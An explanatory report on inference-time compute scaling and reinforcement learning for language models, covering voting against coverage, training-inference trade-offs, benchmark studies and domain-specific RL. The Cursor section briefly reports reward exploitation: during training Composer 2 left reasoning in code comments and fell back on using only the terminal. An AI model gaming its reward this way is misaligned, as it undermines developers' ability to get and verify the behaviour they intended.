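Coverage is only useful if the system can pick out a correct attempt. A proof checker does this reliably for formal mathematics, but a test suite is less reliable for code. The tests in the invoice task, for example, accepted a program that gets the year 2100 wrong. Most other work has no such check, so the system has to rely on a vote or another model's judgement.

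Majority voting can be less accurate than a single attempt. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a question with three possible answers, which a model produces with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the first is right, so a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. As the number of attempts grows, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) approaches 100%, but the accuracy of a majority vote approaches zero, because the most common answer is the second one, which is wrong.

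A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn voting from harmful to very useful, though further improvement can shrink the gain. If a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a vote among 101 attempts lowers its accuracy to about 2%, a loss of 38 points. If a newer model is right 60% of the time, the same vote raises its accuracy to about 98%, a gain of 38 points. At 90%, the gain is 10 points.

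Voting can't score higher on a benchmark than the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is correct. According to Bay and Yearick, the vote usually settles within a few dozen samples. They cite earlier research in which voting and scoring by a second model stopped improving after several hundred samples, while coverage continued to rise.

Epoch AI's analysis of results for AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, showed a similar gap. Performance kept improving with more samples when any correct sample counted as a solution, but levelled off when the system had to filter its samples and submit only ten.

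Agents have the same difficulty. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. With more attempts, the agents produced at least one correct answer on more of the tasks, but they often failed to identify it, so the accuracy of their chosen answers lagged behind.

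Li and colleagues also tried longer runs with five of the models. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the harness prompted it to continue until it had used a set number of tokens. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. Individual tasks switched back and forth between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. Some of this switching was chance, because each budget was a separate run, and some may have come from long histories interfering with the agent's reasoning. The test is harsher than ordinary use, where an agent can stop when it has a good answer.

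*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* compares a system's gain over a single attempt with the gain from perfect selection, to find out whether the system is limited more by its attempts or by how it chooses among them. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 80% of the time, and the system's chosen answer is right 50% of the time. The system has then gained 20 of the 50 percentage points that perfect selection would add, or 40%. It would benefit more from a better selector than from an eleventh attempt.

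### The exchange rate with training compute

Developers can reach the same performance with less training if they use more compute at inference. Epoch AI estimated how much more they would need, using evidence on five techniques, including search, repeated sampling and chain-of-thought prompting.

| Type of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About a factor of 10 |
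| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About a factor of 100 |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many permitted attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 |

The last row is the least certain. It comes from coding and formal proofs, and Epoch AI had to extrapolate over twice the range of the available data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, coverage levelled off. The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, which longer reasoning can't supply.

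In the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that ten times more inference compute is often equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. This agrees with the first row but doesn't independently confirm it, because Ord relies partly on the same analysis.

The rate at which extra inference compute can replace training compute can change as models improve. In experiments with AlphaZero agents playing the board game Hex, weaker agents needed a bit more than 1.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of extra search to save one order of magnitude of training. Stronger agents needed only 1.1 orders of magnitude of extra search to save 1.6 of training. Close to perfect play, this trade-off no longer held, because larger networks could not reach that level without search. In these experiments, better agents therefore gained more from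 search until they had almost no room left to improve.

The rate also depends on how the developer trained the model. Roberts and colleagues worked out the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts for a given computing budget, and tested it on 106 models with up to 901 million weights. A small model needs less computation per attempt, so it can make more attempts. In one comparison with equal budgets, a model with 37 million weights could make about 24 attempts for each one by a model with 901 million. On simple reasoning questions, the small model's coverage was 57.9%, against 18.4% for the large one. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and achieving these scores in practice would require perfect selection.

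### L-shaped curves

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that reach a certain score form a roughly L-shaped curve. In the middle, the curve slopes down because more training allows less inference. On the left it becomes almost vertical, because a model with too little training can't reach the score with any amount of inference. On the right it becomes almost horizontal, because even a well-trained model needs some minimum of inference. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* estimates that the middle stretch, where one kind of compute can replace the other, spans a few orders of magnitude in many cases.

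Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for such curves in public test results for more recent models to find out whether extra inference could defeat a proposed international limit on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by estimated training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten highest scores in each band.

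On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of models scored 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as many tokens at inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but these two token counts differ by a factor of 14 (1.16 orders of magnitude). Both figures fall within the range that Epoch AI gave for most language tasks.

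The exchange may be more favourable than it looks from token counts, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the compute for a single inference is close to the square root of the training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then use about a third as much computation per token, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much computation.

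A more serious weakness is that each curve combines different models. The ten best results at 100,000 tokens may come from one group of models and the ten best at a million from another, so the shape of a curve doesn't show whether any particular model improved with more tokens. A band with many models is also likely to have higher top scores than a band with few. Most companies don't disclose their training compute, so sorting the models into bands relies on estimates. The 1.4 figure is one reading from one benchmark, and its agreement with the older estimate only mildly supports both.

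Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same date. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model's score rose between low and high reasoning effort, relative to the increase in tokens. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks.

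The post interprets this differently in its summary and its conclusion. The summary says that smaller models benefit more from inference on easier tasks, while the conclusion says that inference replaces training most effectively on harder ones. The data support the summary. For inference to replace training, the less trained model has to catch up by thinking longer. On the hard benchmarks, the better trained model gained more from extra tokens, so giving both models more tokens widened the gap. This is also weak evidence, from only two models, against the idea that uplift on hard tasks shrinks as models improve.

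The exchange rate can be used to estimate roughly how long extra inference can keep an older model level with newer ones. If effective training compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, the older model would need about 14 times as many tokens to match a new model after one year, and about 200 times as many after two. At some point no number of tokens would be enough. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the dollar cost of reaching a given capability drops quickly. This makes the first few increases in tokens easier to afford, but users of the new model can spend more on inference too.

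### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided the pooling problem by running the same models at many budgets. They tested six general models on five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to twelve models.

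All six models used the same simple harness, which summarised the earlier part of any run that exceeded the context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if it kept submitting the same answer. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those runs it received feedback on whether each submission was correct.

A run counted as a success if any submission was right, so the scores measure coverage. McFadyen and colleagues separately checked the runs without feedback by counting only the first or the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved on to a worse one. The findings about longer runs and parallel runs did not change.

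The table compares the highest budget usually used in published tests with the largest budget in the experiment. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the experiment extended some budgets far more than others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
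| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

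The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but uneven, and they have a margin of error of 10 to 11 points either way. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each task is worth more than 8 points.

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit, and at that rate a tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference, so returns were clearly exhausted, at least with this harness and grading method.

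The cybersecurity benchmarks were a set of 71 short tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and one long simulated scenario, with a budget of up to 100 million. Scores were still rising at the token limit for all ten models tested on the short tasks and for three of the five tested on the long scenario.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps most on tasks where the model can use it productively, for example to explore, use tools or check its work. This would explain the contrast between FrontierMath and HealthBench, but they did not test this idea directly.

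### Do newer models gain less?

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at budgets where most later models kept improving. The pattern was somewhat weaker without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. There was no clear pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, and every model levelled off early on HealthBench.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's score rose once it had begun to solve tasks, and compared this slope with the model's release date. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every newer model had a steeper slope than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on the short cybersecurity tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. With six models, a correlation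 has to reach about 0.87 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Only the cybersecurity result, which covers ten models, is strong by itself.

These results suggest that, on some long tasks, newer models gain more from a larger budget than older models do. A test at a small fixed budget would then understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones.

Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend. Slopes fell steadily on the AIME mathematics problems but rose and fell on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. Returns diminished in every period, although newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and the budget that gave the best score grew over time on most of the benchmarks.

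The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark they share, and neither found a clear trend in slope there. McFadyen and colleagues found the steeper slopes on long tasks in which the model uses tools, and Ruiloba Portilla's data hardly cover such tasks. McFadyen and colleagues' method is also more reliable, because it follows each model across budgets. Newer models may well have become better at using long runs without gaining any more from extra thought about a single question.

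McFadyen and colleagues divided progress into three parts to find out what had improved. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. For the tasks within its reach, efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs, and reliability is how often it solves them. The table shows the estimated change in each from the oldest to the newest model on tasks of average difficulty.

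| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on every benchmark, and on FrontierMath and TerminalBench it improved most on the harder tasks. The efficiency figures may understate progress, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens. But the results were broadly similar when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

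The coverage formula helps explain why reach and reliability affect uplift differently. Extra attempts become much more valuable when a task comes within reach, because its success rate rises from almost zero to a few per cent or more. They add fewer points as a model solves the task more reliably and the success rate moves towards 100%. A new model brings some tasks within reach and solves others more reliably, so the uplift on a whole benchmark can grow while the benchmark is hard and shrink as it becomes easy, even though the add-on works in the same way throughout.

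McFadyen and colleagues did find that splitting a token budget into ten equal runs, instead of using it all on one long run, tended to help newer models less. They again counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On average, the ten short runs did better by 28 points on HealthBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on each of the other two benchmarks. This advantage tended to be smaller for models released later on all five benchmarks, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.73. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with the single long run.

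None of those five correlations is statistically significant with six models, and some of the decline may be a ceiling effect. More importantly, the comparison holds total tokens fixed, so it suggests that newer models need to start again less, but doesn't show that they benefit less from a larger budget. The advantage of splitting the budget fell most clearly on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the slope for single runs tended to rise.

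## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A bigger token budget only helps a model that can use it, and models learn to use long chains of thought largely through RL. OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Progress sped up around the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on a general index of capabilities before April 2024, and by about 15 points a year after that.

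RL and longer reasoning both contributed, but a developer pays for RL only once, while the cost of longer reasoning recurs with every use.

### Two ways to split the gain

A clean test would run the same model before and after RL, with several lengths of reasoning each time. Outsiders can rarely do this because RL makes answers longer even when the user switches extended reasoning off, and because companies seldom disclose which earlier model a reasoning model started from. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have started from GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.1.

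Toby Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, to estimate how much of the gain came from RL and how much from longer reasoning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI did the same. They all assumed that Anthropic had built the model by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic made other improvements too, both estimates overstate RL's contribution.

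*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* builds on Ord's earlier work, published a month before in October 2025, which separated the gain from RL itself from the gain from longer reasoning. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points fell close to a straight line. The older model lay slightly below the line. Ord counted that vertical gap as the gain from RL at a fixed length, and the climb along the line as the gain from longer reasoning.

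| Benchmark | RL at fixed length (points) | Longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

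Ho and Berg, who made the Epoch AI estimate that reasoning is worth about ten times more training compute, attribute the gain roughly equally to reasoning training and longer reasoning. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning off and then on. They took the gain with it off as the contribution of reasoning training, and the ratio of the second gain to the first as the contribution of longer reasoning. If the total gain is 10, an even split means that each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

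Most of the disagreement comes from what counts as "no extra reasoning". Even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. The benefit of those tokens is attributed to training in Ho and Berg's method and to length in Ord's. On MATH, Ord's line rises by about 19 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so two to three times as many tokens are worth 6 to 9 points. Attributing those points to RL instead brings its share to 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 35% to 44%, which is not far from half. The remaining difference may come from the units, since one method measures gains in percentage points and the other in multiples of compute.

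The split between RL and length also depends on the order in which they are added, which better data would not change. Ord added RL first, for 6 points, and length second, for 28. But the 28 points require both, because the older model had not learned to use chains of thought 30 times as long. If length were added first, the older model would probably gain little, though it could still use the tokens for repeated attempts and a vote. Most of the gain would then be attributed to RL. Six points is a fair estimate of what RL is worth to someone who needs short answers, but without RL, most of the 34 points would probably disappear.

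With more recent training methods, RL does not always make reasoning longer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL that rewards correct answers but penalises long reasoning. On benchmarks such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. A split between gains from RL and gains from longer reasoning that is based on one early model may therefore not hold for later ones.

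The gains also vary between fields. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined, including one that asks where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, but the year of data from before reasoning models is too little to rule it out.

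### The price of more RL

Ord's second claim is that RL compute buys much less than inference compute. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Each covered roughly a hundredfold increase. Inference took the score from about 20% to 80%, while RL took it from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. If inference compute grows by a factor k, RL compute has to grow by about k² to match it:

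- 3 times more inference is worth about 10 times more RL.
- 100 times more inference is worth about 10,000 times more RL.

A later OpenAI chart of o1 and o3's training fits this pattern. The score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 had about ten times as much RL. But if o3 started from a better model, some of its advantage did not come from RL. The ratio between o3 and GPT-5 was also about three, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison adds little.

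At first, developers were using so little RL that they could still scale it up without adding much to total training compute. If RL compute rises tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute, the total grows by only about 9%. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL before the gains that required little extra compute ran out.

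Whether RL is worth its cost also depends on how much people use the model, and heavy use can justify RL even though it takes a larger proportional increase in compute than longer answers do. On Ord's figures, a developer can get the same improvement from ten times as much RL or from three times as many tokens per answer. If RL already costs as much as pretraining, the extra RL costs nine times the pretraining bill, and the extra tokens cost twice the existing inference bill. RL is then cheaper if, without the longer answers, inference over the model's lifetime would cost more than 4.5 times the pretraining bill. When RL cost only 1% as much as pretraining, the threshold was 0.045 times the pretraining bill.

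In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that extra inference often beats extra RL on tasks a model can already solve, and that RL helps with new tasks largely by making long outputs useful. It objected to two other parts of the argument.

The first objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which partly uses Epoch AI's data, found the same range across a large set of benchmark prices.

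This is good evidence of overtaking, but not that the uplift from longer reasoning is shrinking, because the newer model may gain just as much from it. The newest capabilities can still be expensive when they first appear. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly in real work.

The other objection is that the data on RL are thin. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original chart. Better training methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI points to experiments in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. If the slope of OpenAI's RL curve doubled and its inference curve stayed the same, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 100 times more RL compute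 instead of 10,000 times more. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only that the 10,000 figure is sensitive to the training method.

Company reports from 2026 show that RL can keep improving a model over long runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports steady gains over thousands of training steps, starting from a base model that had seen no examples of written-out reasoning. Meta reports similar curves for Muse Spark, including on tasks outside the training set. In both cases, scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of RL compute or steps, so each further point took more training than the last. Neither company compared these gains with those from inference compute, so Ord's ratio still depends on a handful of OpenAI charts.

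Critics of Ord's argument also point out that inference can produce training data. A developer can let a model reason at great length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them in fewer steps. Some of the recurring inference cost then becomes a one-time training cost. This seems right for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's reasoning, already works this way. The objection weakens the claim that the inference cost is permanent more than it weakens the estimate of RL's slope.

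### Better odds or new abilities

In a typical RL method, the model makes perhaps 8 or 16 attempts at each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. This suggests that RL might only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after RL. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

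Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The original model also assigned high probability to the RL model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RL made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation, by contrast, raised the score however many attempts the model was given, because the stronger model supplied solutions that the smaller one lacked.

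On this account, RL does in advance some, but not all, of what repeated sampling and a good selector would do at inference. Across six RL algorithms, the trained model's score with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the original model's coverage with 256 attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give a different explanation for the narrowing. Suppose a model gets one of eight training attempts right. If its true success rate is one in eight, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it still makes the model favour a smaller set of solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. (This requires a training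 rule that penalises failures outright, since a rule that only compares attempts would learn nothing from them.)

Their results also show that RL can reduce the gain from an inference add-on. After five passes through the training problems, the model averaged 37.3% with one attempt and 75.2% with 256 attempts across two mathematics benchmarks. After twenty passes, it averaged 37.7% and 70.6%, so the gain from extra attempts shrank from 37.9 to 32.9 points. The single-attempt score barely changed, so a ceiling effect does not explain the smaller gain.

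Chen and colleagues also found that during ordinary RL, the model began solving some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number that the original had solved. The new successes don't prove that the model acquired new abilities, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise treats success over many attempts as a useful but imperfect measure of what a model can do before RL.

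RL can widen coverage too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families on mathematics problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. On mathematics benchmarks, coverage with 1,024 attempts usually fell. But on BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the model's single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%, so the uplift from 1,024 attempts grew from about 30 points to 41. Adding coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming-contest benchmark.

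Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies used in answers to 240 questions. The Qwen model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before RL and 2.66 afterwards. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might still use that strategy if given a thousand attempts, and Cheng and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities of existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow coverage.

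Other recent work is divided on whether RL gives models new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves simple steps the model can already perform, and so creates composite abilities it lacked.

These positions may be closer than they look. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. With twenty steps, the success rate rises from about one in a million to 12%. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now complete a twenty-step task that it was very unlikely to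 complete before in any realistic number of attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that RL sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

Most of these experiments used open models with no more than 32 billion weights and short RL runs, so they are weaker evidence about the long runs used to train the leading models. Meta reports that RL on Muse Spark raised the success rate on the training tasks both with one attempt and with 16. Sixteen attempts is too few to settle the dispute, because the losses that Yue and colleagues found often appeared only with many more attempts.

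### Curves that level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how performance changes with RL compute. For a fixed model and training set, the success rate R on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one of their comparisons, B was about 2 for their best method. With that value, the model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. These are diminishing returns in the plainest sense. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, including in a run of 100,000 hours.

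Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. When Khatri and colleagues increased the numerical precision of one calculation in an early version of their method, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems also raised it, as did allowing 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000, although the longer outputs slowed progress at first. The effects of RL and longer reasoning are therefore hard to separate during training too, because the length of the attempts limits how much RL can achieve. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

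The steady gains that Microsoft and Meta report don't contradict these findings, and they are weak evidence about how far away the ceiling is, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to 200 steps of training and could hardly tell them apart. When they continued to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

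### Better base models and the limits of size

RL appears to help a better base model more. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), using small chess models because they could control all the pretraining data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining started RL with higher scores and improved faster. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

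This is the opposite of shrinking uplift, at least while scores are far from the ceiling. For the chess model with 20 million weights, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, because the model needed enough pretraining before it could make good use of RL. However, these results are for single attempts. With 16 attempts, RL barely helped the larger chess models, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. On hard puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

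How much post-training can improve a small model depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues used their collection of models to estimate the score that only 2% of models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion weights, they compared the earliest and latest releases.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematical reasoning) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

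In mathematics, the upper limit on small models' scores rose almost to the maximum. It also rose on MMLU-Pro, but larger models kept a clear lead. Base models already scored close to the best post-trained models on knowledge, but far below them in mathematics. This is what one would expect if RL mainly teaches a model to use what it has already learned.

Some of the small models' progress in mathematics probably came from better pretraining rather than RL. Two models with 13 billion weights can differ greatly in pretraining compute, because one may have been trained on much more text. When Zhang and colleagues grouped models by pretraining compute instead of size, the limit in mathematics rose mainly for models pretrained with a lot of compute, and they found little sign of a general rise among those with less. An older model that had little pretraining may therefore gain much less from today's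 RL methods than the 94% figure suggests, and on questions of knowledge it is likely to stay behind larger models however long it reasons.

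## Reinforcement learning for a single domain

Few companies can afford to pretrain a leading model, but many can download an open-weight model and train it further on their own kind of work. The best general models are usually well ahead of the model the company starts from, so domain-specific RL has to close that gap before it gives the company any lead.

Most of the published evidence is about newer general models overtaking domain-trained ones. It shows little about whether the uplift from domain training shrinks as base models improve, because hardly anyone has published results for the same training on both an older and a newer base model.

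### How a developer makes a specialist

The first step is to choose a starting model. It has to succeed at some of the tasks already, or RL has nothing to reinforce, and it has to be cheap enough to run. Cursor compared candidates for Composer 2 on their coding knowledge, their ability to keep track of changing information, and their accuracy in predicting the company's own code. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

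Some developers continue pretraining on text from the field before RL. To test whether this helps, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then applied identical RL to each version. The versions that predicted code better earned more reward after the same number of RL steps. This agrees with the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, in which better pretrained models gained more from RL.

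Next, the developer builds tasks and an environment where the model can attempt them. Each of Composer 2's attempts ran on a separate virtual machine. For office work, Mercor (2026), a company that recruits professionals to write training tasks, describes "worlds" that contain the documents, spreadsheets and applications of a realistic business.

The reward is harder to design because the model will exploit whatever the reward leaves out. Cursor rewarded Composer 2 for correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. During training, the model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and at one point it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such behaviors and added rewards to correct them.

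Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones, so it subtracted a penalty for effort,

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)],

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort costs (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as x grows. If k were 1 and q were 0.5, for instance, a unit would cost 1 at the start of a task and 0.1 once x had reached 99.

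Finally, the developer tests the model on work it has not seen. In a project Mercor described in January 2026, Applied Compute kept two worlds in each field out of training to detect overfitting. Cursor built a benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, and the requests are shorter and vaguer. On held-out tasks, Composer 2 improved both when given one attempt and when given several, so in this case RL did more than make the model favour solutions it already found easily.

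### What a general developer can copy

A general developer can copy most of this process. Researchers have published the main RL algorithms, public code supplies many programming tasks, and anyone with enough money can hire experts to write and grade others. In September 2026, Mercor released a complete script for training a model on office work, along with the resulting weights. Training with the script raised a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 office tasks, from 16.1% to 27.3%. A smaller Qwen model trained in a similar way beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

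Records of how people use a product and what happened afterwards are harder to get. Intercom, a customer service company, trains its model on whether customers' problems were resolved, and its agent Fin resolves about two million a week. Cursor's product page *Composer* describes a similar loop in which the company releases new versions of the model several times a day and uses developers' interactions with them as the reward.

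Expert judgement can be just as hard to copy if the experts cannot explain it. The investment firm Bridgewater tested models on six tasks of sorting documents the way its investors would. According to Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to describe how they decide. The firm says the models it trained did better than the leading general models it tested. A general developer could hire other investors to label documents, but their labels might differ from those of Bridgewater's investors.

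The data are more exclusive in some fields than in others. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own coding agents, so they can collect records similar to Cursor's where users allow it, but they have no comparable records of what happens after a shop answers a complaint. Even a company with such records can't always use them. Fin (formerly Intercom) automatically excludes several groups of customers from training, including those whose data it hosts in Europe or Australia.

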